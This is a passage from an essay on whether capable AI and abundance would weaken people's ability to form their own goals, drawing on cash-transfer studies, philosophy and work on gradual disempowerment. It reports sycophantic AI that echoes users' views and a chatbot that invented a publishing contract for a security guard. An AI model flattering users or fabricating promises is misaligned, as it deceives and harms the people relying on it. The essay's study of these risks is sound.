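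*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) did include such a group. It randomly assigned 1,400 American adults to a sycophantic, challenging or neutral AI, or to none, for three weeks, and its title states the main finding. Cheng, who worries about the same thing, told Stanford (2026) that AI makes it easy to avoid friction with other people, though friction can be good for a relationship. But *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) found that a month with an AI designed to seek a relationship with its users had no discernible effect on their emotional or social health.

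Someone who now asks ChatGPT before she asks her sister may have good reasons for the change, since her sister may be asleep or bad at keeping secrets. Some people told Claude they were using it because they could not afford a professional. By contrast, the most dependent users in the study by Sharma and colleagues consulted Claude before almost everything they did, even to decide whether to shower or eat first.

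### Deferring on purpose

People have always handed over decisions, often wisely. A patient lets a surgeon choose the operation, and a convert asks a religious teacher how to pray and whom to forgive. Sharma and colleagues agree that deference is not harmful in itself, and note that adults sometimes choose relationships in which they give up authority. But their grading can't distinguish people who choose to defer from those who have stopped thinking for themselves, because both may regularly ask what is right and accept the answer.

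Taking a surgeon's advice is the easier case. A patient who wants to dig her allotment again lets the surgeon decide how to treat her knee, because the surgeon knows more about knees, but the goal remains her own. A convert also takes advice about what goals to have, as a nun under a vow of obedience may.

Whether a person defers to an adviser or surrenders to him depends on how much of her own judgement she keeps. A convert might defer to a teacher she chose for reasons she can explain, such as how he lives and what his tradition asks of people. If he told her to cut off her sister, she would notice that this conflicted with something she cares about, and she could argue with him or leave. A person has surrendered when she can no longer recognise advice as wrong for her, or no longer trusts herself enough to refuse it.

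By this standard, how often someone asks matters less than what she does with the answers. Ruth had already decided what was wrong with her evenings when she asked an assistant to help her find a calmer hobby, and she could have dropped the trains if they bored her. She would be closer to surrender if she asked every evening what she would enjoy and never checked whether she had enjoyed it. Even then, Frankfurt might not object if she wholeheartedly wanted the suggestions to move her, but Benson would object if she had stopped trusting her own judgement.

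AI assistants make it harder for people to know when to rely on the advice they get. Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) point out in *Autonomy by Design* that AI systems rarely give any sign that they are failing. A radiologist can see that a patient has breathed during a scan and knows not to trust the image. Someone who asks an AI assistant about her marriage gets equally fluent advice whether it is good or bad.

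Sycophancy is a different problem, because people consult a teacher partly in case he disagrees with them. A woman whose assistant adapts to her views may think she is deferring to a wiser judge when she is mostly hearing her own initial opinion, stated with more confidence. Nobody has replaced her goals, but she has lost a chance to revise them.

### Losing a skill without losing direction

People who hand over a task for long enough usually get worse at it, but they don't necessarily become less self-directed. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. She can still decide where to go. Buijsman and colleagues make a similar point about a programmer who comes to depend on an AI coding assistant. He may write code less independently but be better able to build what he wants.

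They think the loss is more serious when it affects how people make decisions and form values. They cite studies in which doctors who relied on AI became less confident in their own diagnoses, and in which students gave worse feedback on each other's work after researchers took away an AI's prompts. People may lose both the skill and the ability to tell when their own judgement is sound, which makes it harder to overrule the machine when it is wrong. These studies looked at work and education, so they are only weak evidence about how people decide what to want.

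Some everyday tasks involve both kinds of skill. A man who has an assistant write to his landlord may lose only the knack of writing formal letters. If it also writes his messages to his adult daughter, he may lose more, because searching for the words was partly how he worked out what he wanted to tell her. He probably keeps most of that ability if he still rewrites drafts that don't express what he means.

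## What do people do with their lives when they no longer need to earn?

If machines take over most paid work and people share in what the machines produce, many people will have to decide what to do with days that a job used to fill. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), John Maynard Keynes predicted that within a century living standards in progressive countries would be four to eight times as high, and suggested that a fifteen-hour working week might be enough. He thought people's lasting problem would then be how to use their freedom "to live wisely and agreeably and well".

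Keynes dreaded the end of the need to earn, because people had learned to strive rather than enjoy. Some of the rich already lived without that need, and he judged that most of those with no duties or ties had "failed disastrously" to find a good use for their freedom. He was more hopeful about the long run. He thought the struggle for money had taught people to value means above ends, like a man who loves his cat only for its kittens, and the kittens only for theirs. Once people no longer needed to struggle, they could learn to enjoy things for their own sake again.

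Incomes in rich countries have grown roughly as Keynes predicted, but working hours have fallen much less than he expected. The economist Kaushik Basu, in Project Syndicate's *Economic Possibilities for Our Overworked Grandchildren*, calls his prediction about hours "far off the mark". Keynes suggested one reason people might keep working. Some needs are satisfied only by having more than other people, and those needs may have no limit. The family Galbraith describes, which always wants two more things than it has, would also keep working.

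No society has had machines that could supply nearly everything, so the nearest evidence comes from people who have less need to earn because of luck, an experiment or old age.

### Swedish lottery winners

In *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply*, Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues used official records to follow about 200,000 working-age Swedish lottery players. They compared people who had the same chance of winning a given sum, so any differences should be due to the money. For every million kronor won (about $140,000), winners earned about 11,000 kronor less a year, or 5.5% of average earnings. The drop began immediately, lasted more than ten years and came mostly from shorter hours. Winners were no more likely than other players to change employer or occupation, and they earned less from self-employment.

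Few lottery winners seem to have used the money to start a business they had always dreamed of. In *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being*, Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020) surveyed 3,362 players 5 to 22 years after the draw. Each $100,000 won raised life satisfaction by 0.037 SD, or about 0.07 points on a scale from 0 to 10, and the effect showed no sign of fading. The effects on happiness and mental health were smaller and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Satisfaction with finances seems to account for most of the gain in life satisfaction. Winners may also have been happier with their spare time, but that result fell just short of statistical significance.

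Most of these winners spent their prizes slowly and invested much of the money cautiously, contrary to the popular story that winners squander their money and ruin their lives. But few of them could have stopped earning. The researchers calculated that a $100,000 prize could pay about $6,000 a year for twenty years, while the median household had $47,000 a year to spend. Replacing that income for twenty years would have taken a prize of nearly $800,000, and fewer than a hundred of the people surveyed had won more than $600,000.

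### A thousand dollars a month

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, announced in 2016 that he wanted to fund a study of guaranteed income. According to CBS News' *Here's what a Sam Altman-backed basic income experiment found*, one of his questions was whether people would "sit around and play video games" or create things. The research organisation OpenResearch ran the resulting study in Texas and Illinois. For three years, 1,000 randomly chosen people received $1,000 a month with no conditions, while 2,000 others received $50. All were aged 21 to 40 and had low or modest incomes. The larger payment was about 40% of the average participant's household income.

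*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) found that recipients worked one to two fewer hours a week than the comparison group and were 4.1 percentage points less likely to have a job. Their partners cut their hours by about as much. Participants also logged their activities on their phones in fifteen-minute blocks. Recipients used the extra time mainly for leisure, and the researchers could rule out even small increases in childcare, exercise or self-improvement. Recipients reported greater well-being than the comparison group in the first year, but the difference had disappeared by the second.

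The money had a clearer effect on people's plans than on what they did. OpenResearch's *Key Findings* (2024) on agency reports that by the end of the programme, recipients were 6 percentage points more likely to intend to get more education. In the third year, they were 5 points more likely to have an idea for a business. On average they were no more likely to have started one, although women and Black recipients were. Recipients were also 3.3 points more likely to have taken some education or training in the final year. However, most of the education results were not statistically significant once the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes tested.

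The average for education may hide a difference between age groups. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (CBPP), an American think tank, reports in *With Stronger Income Support, Young Adults Shifted Focus From Work to School* that participants in their twenties worked 1.84 hours a week less than their peers in the comparison group and spent 1.08 hours more on higher education. Participants in their thirties, if anything, spent less time on it. CBPP warns that with so many comparisons in the study, some of these differences will be due to chance.

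OpenResearch concludes that the money increased people's agency, which it describes as the ability and resources to pursue goals that fit their values. That seems fair for planning. Some participants had previously been too busy getting through the month to think about the future, and people in that position can't do much to revise their goals. But intending to study takes little effort, and the trial found much less change in what people went on to do.

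The interviews in OpenResearch's *Key Findings* on employment give a better idea of what the hours meant. Nathan halved his fifty-hour week to be with his four-year-old son, and they went fishing, gardened and fixed cars together. Shawn had been working 72 hours a week and hoped to start a music company, but one day he decided to take a break and mostly played a video game. Some of Nathan's afternoons and all of Shawn's would be recorded as leisure in a time diary. Shawn may have been neglecting his ambition, or he may have needed a rest after those hours. He said he had felt himself becoming overwhelmed and wanted to stop before it got worse, which makes the break sound deliberate.

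### The same experiment with people living alone

*Cash Transfers, Mental Health and Agency* (Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues, 2025) reports on a German trial that gave people a similar sum and got rather different results.

| | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Payment for three years | $1,000 a month | €1,200 a month |
| Recipients and comparison group | 1,000 and 2,000 | 107 and 1,580 |
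| Household | About three people on average | One person at the start |
| Paid work | One to two hours a week less | No fall in the share working |
| Time with friends | No clear change | 1.3 hours a week more |
| Well-being | Better in the first year only | Better throughout, and still better 18 months after the payments ended |

The German recipients' life satisfaction rose by 0.43 standard deviations (SD) relative to the comparison group, and their sense of purpose in life by 0.25 SD. They slept more, saved about a third of the money and gave away 7 to 8% of it. The German broadcaster DW reports that they kept working about 40 hours a week on average, and that more of them changed jobs or began studying than in the comparison group. By the end, the gain in their satisfaction with their income had roughly halved, but most of the other improvements had not faded. Bohmann and colleagues think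 these improvements lasted because people had used the money to change how they lived.

They also suggest that the American payments did less because recipients had to share them with a household, and because Germany has a stronger safety net. Both explanations are plausible but untested. The German trial had only 107 recipients, and its result for purpose is less secure than the others because the recipients began with a slightly weaker sense of purpose than the comparison group. Without an adjustment for that difference, the effect is only weakly significant.

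### Screens, retirement and young men

People spend much of the free time they gain on screens. Aguiar, Hurst and Karabarbounis (2013), in *Time Use During the Great Recession*, found that when Americans' paid hours fell, about half of the lost hours went to leisure, mostly sleep and television, and about 30% went to housework and similar tasks. Most of these people had not wanted to work less, and people worried about paying the rent may be less inclined to take up new pursuits.

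Retired people are a better comparison in some ways, because they usually have a pension and many of their friends have stopped working too. The Pew Research Center reported in 2019 that Americans aged 60 and over spent more than half of their leisure time, over four hours a day, in front of screens. Some of them were still working, and ill health keeps others at home. Retired people also chose their interests decades ago, so they may be a poor guide to what a twenty-year-old would do if she never had to earn.

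Some evidence suggests that better entertainment leads younger people to work less. *Leisure Luxuries and the Labor Supply of Young Men* (Aguiar, Bils and colleagues, 2017) estimates this effect by comparing the growth in young men's gaming with the growth their extra leisure would predict. For example, if young men with 10% more leisure normally spend 20% more time gaming, but their leisure grows by 10% and their gaming by 50%, the paper attributes the additional gaming to better games and computers. The published version (2020) applies the method to men aged 21 to 30. The 2017 paper estimates that these improvements explain about half of the increase in younger men's leisure since 2004. It also estimates that they reduced younger men's working hours by 1.5 to 3%, which is 38% to 79% of the difference between the declines in younger and older men's hours.

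This estimate comes from a model, not an experiment. A stronger taste for gaming would also look much the same in a time diary as a better game, so the method can't easily show whether young men were getting more of what they already wanted or their preferences had changed.

Hours of screen time also don't show whether people are directing their own lives. Owen, Leila and Ruth would write identical diary entries for their evenings with the steam trains. A widower who watches four hours of television may have chosen it over things he enjoys less, or he may switch it on each afternoon because nothing else occurs to him.

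### Feeling self-directed

Psychologists have tried to measure the difference by asking people. According to Edward Deci and Richard Ryan's self-determination theory, everyone needs autonomy, competence and close relationships. People answering a common questionnaire report how far they feel "a sense of choice and freedom in the things I undertake", and whether their decisions reflect what they really want. In this theory, autonomy means endorsing what one does, as in Frankfurt's account, and does not require independence from others.

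People who report more autonomy also tend to report greater well-being. In *General Need for Autonomy and Subjective Well-Being*, Yu, Levesque-Bristol and Maeda (2018) combined 36 samples from the United States and East Asia and found a correlation a little under 0.5, about equally strong in both regions. That is fairly strong for psychology, though it leaves most of the variation in well-being unexplained. Chen and colleagues (2015) found similar links among young people in Belgium, China, Peru and the United States.

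Culture seems to matter more when it comes to who makes the choice. In an experiment by Iyengar and Lepper (1999), Anglo-American children worked hardest at puzzles they had picked themselves, while Asian-American children worked hardest at puzzles they believed their mothers had picked for them. A defender of the theory can reasonably reply that the Asian-American children endorsed their mothers' choices, but this makes the theory harder to refute, since almost any choice by someone else can then count as autonomous if the person is happy with it.

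Most of this research is correlational, so feeling free may make people happier, happier people may feel freer, or money or good health could produce both. The German trial helps a little, because Bohmann and colleagues assigned the money at random and found that it increased both perceived autonomy and well-being. That doesn't show that the autonomy caused the well-being, since the recipients also slept better and saw more of their friends.

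The questionnaires also measure whether people feel self-directed, which can differ from whether they are. Leila with a flawless feed would report a great deal of choice and freedom. If that feeling is what makes people happy, an engineered want could make her as happy as any other. These studies can't show whether self-direction matters apart from happiness.

### New ends, old ends or drift?

None of the lottery or cash studies asked people what they wanted for its own sake before the money came and again years later. How people used their time and money suggests that most kept pursuing the goals they already had. The Swedish winners stayed in their occupations and worked slightly less, Nathan saw more of his son, and the Germans saw more of their friends.

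Even the courses and business ideas, the most likely signs of new goals, are weak evidence. Someone who enrols on a nursing course may have wanted to be a nurse for years but been unable to afford it, and a business is often just a means to an income. The evidence of drift is no better. The Americans may have spent some of their extra leisure on things they wouldn't have chosen on reflection, and their well-being returned to normal after a year, but that may be because they got used to the money.

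These people still lived among others who worked. A winner who quits his job is free on weekdays while his friends are at work, and strangers still ask him what he does. If everyone stopped working, he would have more company but might miss the routines that other people's jobs gave his week. The recipients in both trials also knew that the payments would end after three years, which gave them a good reason to keep their jobs.

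None of them had machines that could carry out any project, either. Someone who won enough money to restore an old boat still had to learn how to do it or find a boatbuilder, and along the way he could discover that he liked planing wood more than sailing. If a machine could deliver the finished boat within days, he might never find that out.

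## Could people be able to get almost anything and still not set their own goals?

The finished boat is a small example of a general worry. People often find out what they care about while working for something else, so machines that do the work may leave them fewer chances to find out. As an argument, it goes like this:

1. People form many of their ends partly through effort, failure and practice.
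2. Very capable machines will remove the need for most of that effort.
3. People who don't need to make the effort will mostly not make it.
4. So people may be able to get almost anything they ask for, yet have less to go on when they decide what to ask for.

People could be able to get almost anything and still not set their own goals, even if nobody manipulated them and their machines were honest and obedient. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set goals one could plausibly reach, and then to reach them reliably. By that definition, someone whose machines carry out every instruction can still lack the first ability. The paper's list of ways to lose control includes becoming unable to set goals in one area of life and being unable to change a goal once it is set.

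### Learning to want something

The philosopher Agnes Callard uses the word aspiration for the process by which people work to care about something new. Her main example is a student in a music class who wants to love music for its own sake but doesn't yet. As Katsafanas (2019) explains in *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration*, this student also wants a good grade, but unlike a classmate who wants only the grade, she would refuse any shortcut to it that didn't also help her appreciate music. She can't say what she expects to get from the class, and she may have to promise herself chocolate to sit through a symphony, which someone who already loved music wouldn't need to do.

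In *The Problem of Self-Creation*, Callard (2018) adapts a puzzle from the philosopher Galen Strawson to this student. If her new love of music follows from things she already values, she has only worked out what she valued all along. If it doesn't, it came to her by luck or from outside. Either way, she doesn't seem to have given herself a new value. Callard answers that the student repeats things until she gets them right, before she knows what counts as right, and judges her efforts by the standards of the person she is trying to become. She understands that person better as she goes along.

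Callard also argues that people don't acquire a value by approving of it. A person can conclude that she ought to love music and still be bored by it. Ruth's wish for a calmer hobby didn't give her one either, and she had to spend some weeks watching people mend boilers. Teachers and parents can help, but Callard thinks they usually can't change what someone values unless that person takes part.

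Some goals need much less work. Callard discusses an investment banker who had wanted to be a clown since he was a teenager. His parents discouraged him, so he worked in computers and then on Wall Street before leaving for clown school. He had to resist other people's expectations, but he had little to learn about what he wanted. A machine that paid his bills would have let him pursue the same goal sooner.

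Katsafanas doubts that aspiration needs a special explanation. He used to hate running, though he liked being outdoors and clearing his head. As he kept at it, running became easier, and he found unexpected pleasures in it, such as control over his own fatigue. Eventually he loved running itself. He thinks ordinary desires explain each stage, and that the music student can likewise say that people she respects love music and she would like to see why. This is a good objection to Callard's theory of reasons, but it doesn't refute the argument about machines, because Katsafanas came to love running by running. If a machine had cleared his head in some easier way, it would have satisfied one of his original desires, but he wouldn't have come to love running.

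### Why a forecast may not be enough

If people mostly learn what they want by trying things, even a highly capable machine may be unable to tell them the result in advance. The philosopher L. A. Paul gives a reason in an essay for Oxford University Press's blog. She asks the reader to imagine a single chance to become a vampire. All your friends have done it and say they would never go back, but they can't explain why to a human. You can't know what the life is like until you have it, and having it will change what you want. Your preferences as a human and as a vampire may therefore conflict, and it isn't clear which should decide.

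Paul thinks that the choice to have a first child has the same structure. An AI might tell a woman that 94% of people like her are glad they became parents. That is useful to know, but parenthood has already changed the people who gave that opinion. Paul suggests that people facing such choices should ask whether they want to discover who they will become. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, applies Paul's point to AI advice. Ji thinks that a score or ranking can make a future look settled before anyone has tested what it would be like to live it. A person may then feel that she has chosen when she has mostly gone along, even if she had plenty of options.

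Something similar can happen in much smaller tasks. *The Boundaries of Automation* (Fourati, Schütze and colleagues, 2026) describes someone who asks an AI for a picture of a modern coffee shop. After seeing several, she realises that she wants a warm, quiet neighbourhood café. She may have wanted that from the start and lacked the words, the pictures may have made a vague idea more definite, or they may have changed her standard. If she only lacked the words, a better system could have guessed what she meant. But if the pictures changed her standard, automation faces an obstacle, because before she saw them she did not have the preference the system would need to guess.

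A cleverer system might predict that she would end up preferring the café and draw it immediately. Fourati and colleagues reply that she might reject it, because she hasn't made the comparisons that would have led her to like it. If the system then talked her into liking it, its explanation would be shaping her preference in place of those comparisons. They conclude that people will have to take part in such tasks however capable AI becomes.

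That would be reassuring if people insisted on taking part, but someone can accept the first picture of a coffee shop because it is nice enough. Fourati and colleagues also worry about this, and use "target collapse" to mean that a system's early suggestions narrow what people go on to want. Their paper is theoretical and reports no experiment. People also usually want a picture of a coffee shop for some other purpose, so the example is only a model of how they might form goals they value for their own sake.

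Rousse (2026), in *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, treats caring about things as a set of skills: letting something unplanned catch one's interest, putting a vague concern into words, committing oneself without guarantees, and making and keeping promises with others. People keep these skills only by using them, and a system that always offers the best option removes occasions to do so. Rousse fears that people would end up with little that matters to them. He doesn't measure whether any of this is happening, but his list helps explain why the loss could be broader than forgetting a particular skill, such as varnishing a boat. A person who can no longer let anything catch her interest has lost a way of acquiring all sorts of ends.

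### If ends are simply given

David Hume wrote in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". On this view, people use reasoning to learn what causes what, and so how to get what they want, but reasoning alone can't produce an ultimate want. People find that they want company, or to be clowns, and reason from there.

If Hume is right, the worry about machines may seem confused, because better means don't change people's ends, and people can't lose an ability to reason their way to ultimate ends if they never had it. On a related view, which Callard considers in *Proleptic Reasons* (2016), what someone has reason to do depends on what she could arrive at by reasoning well from her present motives. A defender could say that the music student has reason to keep listening because she is already curious and admires people who love music.

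This removes one version of the worry, in which machines weaken a special faculty for choosing ends. But Hume didn't think people's passions stay fixed. In the same book he says that custom and repetition have great power to strengthen or weaken a passion, and can even turn pain into pleasure. If habits form ends, machines that change people's habits will change their ends. A follower of Hume can therefore accept that people form many ends through practice, and may add that people with different habits would have different ends, not necessarily worse ones.

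Someone who thinks that reason only serves the passions can also make sense of examining one's ends. A man who has always wanted to live by the sea may find, after a winter there, that he had only imagined it in summer. He would not have learned this by reasoning from what he already knew. So even on this view, trying things out is useful, and there is some cause for concern if people stop.

### A world where effort is unnecessary

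In *Deep Utopia*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2024) supposes that people develop superintelligence safely, govern it well and share in the results. People would lose their jobs first, and eventually nothing practical would depend on human effort, which Simon & Schuster's page for the book calls a "post-instrumental condition". Exercise, for instance, would have no practical point once tiny machines in the body kept people fit.

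Bostrom then considers what he calls a plastic utopia, in which people can also redesign their own minds. Callard's student could have a love of music installed the same day. Machines would then have removed the need for effort even in forming goals.

But a woman who can make herself love anything must still choose what to love. If she chooses by her present values, the change only furthers the values she already has, and if she chooses at random, any improvement is luck. This is Strawson's puzzle again. Callard's answer no longer helps, because it depended on the student adjusting her aim as she learned about music.

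The woman could give herself a love of music for a month and then decide whether to keep it. That would partly solve the problem Paul raises, since she would know what loving music is like. If she decided while she still loved it, she would probably want to keep the love, as the vampires do. She could instead set it to end automatically and decide afterwards, when she only remembered it. Nobody can do this now. It would be a better way to explore a new goal than most people have ever had, though she would still need some curiosity to try it.

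Even in a plastic utopia, people can't all have positional goods, such as first place in a contest. Schwitzgebel (2025) makes this point, following Bostrom, in *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia*. The Independent reports that Bostrom offers "five rings of defence" against futility. The last column of the table gives an assessment of how far each ring would help people form their own goals.

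| Defence | What it offers | Help in forming ends |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasure | Technology lets people feel good all the time | Little, since people need not do anything |
| Richer experience | Improved minds can enjoy nature or quantum physics in new ways | Some, if people explore and aren't just shown what to enjoy |
| Activity for its own sake | People do things instead of only watching | A good deal, if they keep at it |
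| Artificial purpose | People set themselves tasks, such as climbing Everest | Depends on how they choose the task |
| Ties to people and traditions | Someone makes a present by hand because of who it is for | A good deal, because other people's wants give them reasons |

Arena Magazine's *A Solved World* lists purposes that Bostrom considers for people in such a world. People could try to make the universe more interesting, honour their elders' traditions, orient themselves towards the good or seek enchantment. A friend could also give someone a purpose by needing that person, and nobody else, to do something.

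Requests between friends and relatives are the most direct challenge to the claim that machines will remove the need for effort. Suppose a grandmother wants her grandson to learn the tune she danced to at her wedding and play it at her ninetieth birthday. A machine could play it better, but she wants him to play it. Implanting the skill in him wouldn't satisfy her either if she wants him to spend the winter learning it. As long as people want such things from each other, technology can't make the effort unnecessary. This could become contrived, with friends inventing errands to keep each other busy, but people already ask each other for many things they could buy.

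In *Bostrom's Deep Utopia*, the economist Robin Hanson quotes a reviewer who complains that Bostrom's book surveys possible answers without settling on one. That is a fair complaint from readers hoping to learn the meaning of life, but someone choosing among purposes may find a survey more useful than a single answer.

### Games and chosen difficulty

People can also work at things nobody needs done. In *The Grasshopper* (1978), the philosopher Bernard Suits defined playing a game as voluntarily trying to overcome unnecessary obstacles. A golfer could drop the ball into the hole by hand, but the rules forbid it, and she accepts the rules because they make golf possible. Suits imagined a Utopia in which machines meet every need and all remaining activity turns out to be a game. One man builds houses that nobody needs. Another works on scientific questions that computers have already answered,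 and refuses to look up the answers.

Suits thought this was the ideal life, but he gave his hero a troubling vision of how it might end. In it, the people of Utopia decide that a life of mere games isn't worth living. So they persuade themselves that houses built by people are better than those built by machines, and that old scientific problems still need solving.

John Danaher defends something like Suits's Utopia in *Automation and Utopia* (2019). He argues that games let people develop skill, achieve difficult things and make friends, even when the result is trivial. Games are also good evidence that people will make an effort when they don't need to. Millions of people still play chess, even though a computer beat the world champion in 1997. The American cash trial is less encouraging, since recipients spent their extra time mainly on leisure, though we can't tell from their time diaries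 how much of that leisure was difficult.

Games are less obviously good practice at setting goals. The rules of chess set a player's aim, and she usually drops it when the game ends. But she chooses to play chess rather than something else, and to carry on after losing thirty games. Over time the game may become part of what she lives for, as running did for Katsafanas. So games can give people lasting goals, but someone who played whichever game her feed suggested would get little practice in choosing them.

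Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, considered the same problem in a series of essays on what would make a very good future worth living in. In *High Challenge* (2008), he describes a future in which machines do all the work and people play computer games. But the games take effort, so people want software to make that effort too, until all that remains is being told they have won. He concludes that removing all work would be a mistake and that people should hope for better challenges. *Living By Your Own Strength* (2008) argues that people lose something when they depend on tools they don't understand and couldn't make. In *Free to Optimize* (2009), he suggests that even a benevolent superintelligence might do best to set stable rules and let people steer their own lives within them.

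Yudkowsky wants people's choices to have real consequences, unlike building a house in Suits's Utopia, but real consequences include disasters. Nobody wants a machine to stand back while a child drowns so that her father can live by his own strength. Once a machine will step in for anything serious, the remaining challenges start to resemble Suits's games, although a friendship or a marriage can still go badly wrong without the kind of danger that would make the machine step in.

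People with established lives face a further problem, which Scripter (2026) calls the accessibility problem. In *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?*, he argues that people build up their identities and projects over decades and can't easily exchange them, so those who lose their work may not find meaning elsewhere. He accepts that there are other sources of meaning, and that some may be better than a job. But someone who has spent thirty years as a long-distance lorry driver, and thinks of himself as a man of the road, may get nothing from chess, however good chess is.

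Rapid change makes it harder for people to form goals of their own. Scripter quotes the philosopher Harvey Lederman, who contrasts adjusting to the washing machine, the dishwasher and the air-conditioner over a lifetime with going through a century of progress in five years. Callard's example of the student illustrates the difficulty, since she needs a whole course, with chocolate as an incentive, to begin loving one new thing.

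Scripter limits his argument to the transition, while work still organises most people's lives, and grants that later generations, who never had jobs, might find meaning in other things. He relies mainly on philosophical theories of meaning. He also cites research by the economists Anne Case and Angus Deaton linking lost jobs to despair in working-class America, but those workers lost marriages, communities and income too. Within its limits, his argument seems right, and it explains why a long list of possible purposes may give a particular lorry driver little comfort.

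### If societies stop needing people

The argument so far has assumed that machines do what people ask. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, questions whether that would last. Companies pay people partly because they need workers, and governments listen to people partly because they need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Culture depends on people to write songs and teach children. If AI took over these jobs, the economy, the state and culture could each become less responsive to what people want, even if no machine seized power. People might become "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes" (quoted in Chin and colleagues).

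The three could also make each other worse. A government that gets most of its revenue from a few automated companies has reason to please them, and the companies can pay for films and news that make the arrangement seem natural. Political scientists have seen something similar in some oil-dependent states, where a ruler who doesn't need to tax people has less reason to bargain with them.

If this happened, people might not be able to get almost anything after all, and what they want could change too. People learn what is worth wanting from schools, songs, neighbours and films, and a culture that no longer depended on people could spread whatever served the systems producing it. Even someone who worked hard to set her own goals would have poorer material to draw on.

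Pensioners seem to be a counterexample, because most don't work and governments still court them. They have votes, savings and legal rights, which everyone could have in an automated economy. Norway is another, since it has a great deal of oil and remains a democracy. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners live in states that still need other people's work, and that Norway was a democracy before it found oil. The reply is reasonable, but it suggests that institutions can survive a loss of economic leverage if they are strong enough beforehand. This hasn't been tested directly, because no state has ever been able to do without nearly everyone's labour.

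### The case that abundance widens self-direction

Optimists can argue that people have had little control over their goals so far. For most of history, farmers' sons became farmers. Plenty of people today take the first job that covers the rent and aren't free to consider what they want until late in life. They have had to pursue what they needed, and the effort this took, such as filling in forms or standing on a late train, often taught them nothing.

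Scripter reports two such arguments, though he resists them. Danaher calls paid work "structurally bad" because of features like hierarchies and limited autonomy, and points out that people already pursue excellence and community in hobbies and voluntary work. The economist Daniel Susskind compares work to opium, saying it gives people a burst of purpose that distracts them from looking for meaning elsewhere. He thinks work matters so much to people now mainly because they spend so much of their lives doing it.

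McCord, in *Tool or Tyrant*, credits markets and modern technology with freeing people from drudgery and sickness and giving them leisure for politics or contemplation. He calls such things "equipment for flourishing", but thinks people still have to use the equipment themselves to flourish. He also fears that AI could leave people passively satisfying preferences that algorithms gave them.

Machines could also make it cheaper to try out a way of life. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill wanted society to allow different "experiments of living", but these take money even when they are allowed. Ji draws on the anthropologist Arjun Appadurai, who thinks that people learn to aspire through role models, recognition and chances to experiment, and that these are shared very unequally. A rich family's daughter can spend three years trying to become an actor, fail, and do something else, while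 a cleaner's daughter may not be able to afford three months.

AI could make it easier to try a new pursuit. Someone who wonders whether she would like making films currently needs a crew, equipment and permission to film. If machines handled all that, she could be directing actors within a week and would soon know whether she liked it. She would still have to make the choices that teach her something. An AI could also patiently teach someone who knows nobody in the field. Callard says that aspirants rely on people who already love what the aspirants are struggling to love. It is unclear whether a machine could fill that role, but it could at least explain what a fugue is at any hour.

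Ji tells a story that supports both the hope and the worry. A security guard in Guangdong who worked twelve-hour shifts wrote poems, and a chatbot discussed them with him at length and praised them. Over several months it also promised him a publishing contract and sent him to a meeting to sign it, but it had made up both. He printed more than five hundred pages of their conversations and took them by train to the company's office. An honest chatbot might have done him a lot of good, because almost nobody else had been willing to talk about his poems.

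The optimists' case requires that machines let people try enough extra things to make up for any drop in the chance that each one becomes a lasting goal. Suppose, using invented figures, that each thing a person seriously tries has a 10% chance of becoming a lasting goal and takes three years of spare time. In thirty years she can try ten things, and the chance that at least one lasts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. If machines cut each attempt to a year, she can try thirty, and the chance rises to 96%. But if the easier attempts teach her so little that each has only a 2% chance, the chance that at least one lasts falls to 45%. To do better than the original 65%, she needs each of the thirty attempts to have at least about a 3.5% chance.

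On these assumptions, making attempts three times as quick helps unless they lose about two-thirds of their power to change her. They probably wouldn't lose that much in film-making, where machines could manage the car park and leave her to work with the actors. But with the violin or a religious life, much of what changes people may lie in the slow and tedious part. Nobody has measured this, and the calculation also assumes that she keeps trying things.

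Adults who get these machines will already have formed some goals and habits. The banker knows he wants to be a clown, and the music student knows what it is like to get better at something difficult. A child who had always been able to get results without practice would have less to draw on. She might still start learning the violin because a friend played it or her grandmother asked her to. But when she sounded terrible and wanted to stop, she would have fewer memories of difficult things that turned out to be worth it.

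## Would it be bad to lose direction of one's goals and be content?

Suppose the child never takes up the violin. She grows up enjoying whatever her machines suggest, approves of her tastes when she thinks about them, and dies at ninety after a happy life. If everyone lived like this, would anything be wrong?

Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932) is the standard picture of a society whose people are content but don't direct their own goals. The World State grows people in bottles, teaches them in their sleep to love their place in life, and hands out a drug called soma for bad moods. Mustapha Mond, one of the ten men who run the world, boasts that people get what they want and never want what they can't get. But the novel also gives readers easier things to object to, since the State stunts the lower castes before birth and exiles people who think too independently.

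A better test is a kinder version in which nobody is stunted or exiled, but something like Leila's flawless feed has shaped everything people care about. They are safe and healthy, their friends are real, and they fully endorse the lives they lead.

### If contentment is what counts

Hedonists about well-being think a life goes well for someone to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain. On their view, people who no longer direct their own goals are no worse off if they are at least as happy as they would have been directing themselves.

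Those who measure well-being by satisfied preferences mostly agree that this loss would not be bad for contented people, since they have what they want. The first generation may have a complaint, because they may have wanted to keep their old goals before the systems changed their preferences. Their grandchildren would not have this complaint, because they never had other goals to keep.

These views deserve more respect than readers of Huxley tend to give them. Someone who has been severely depressed for years might gladly accept contentment without asking who was directing it.

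### Nozick's experience machine

The best-known objection to hedonism is Nozick's *The Experience Machine* (1974). He imagined a tank in which electrodes could make a person feel that she was writing a great novel or making a friend. She would choose her experiences two years at a time and, once inside, believe they were real.

Nozick expected people to refuse to plug into the experience machine, for three reasons. They want to do things, not just experience doing them. They want to be a certain sort of person, and someone floating in a tank is neither brave nor kind. They also want contact with a reality deeper than anything people have made.

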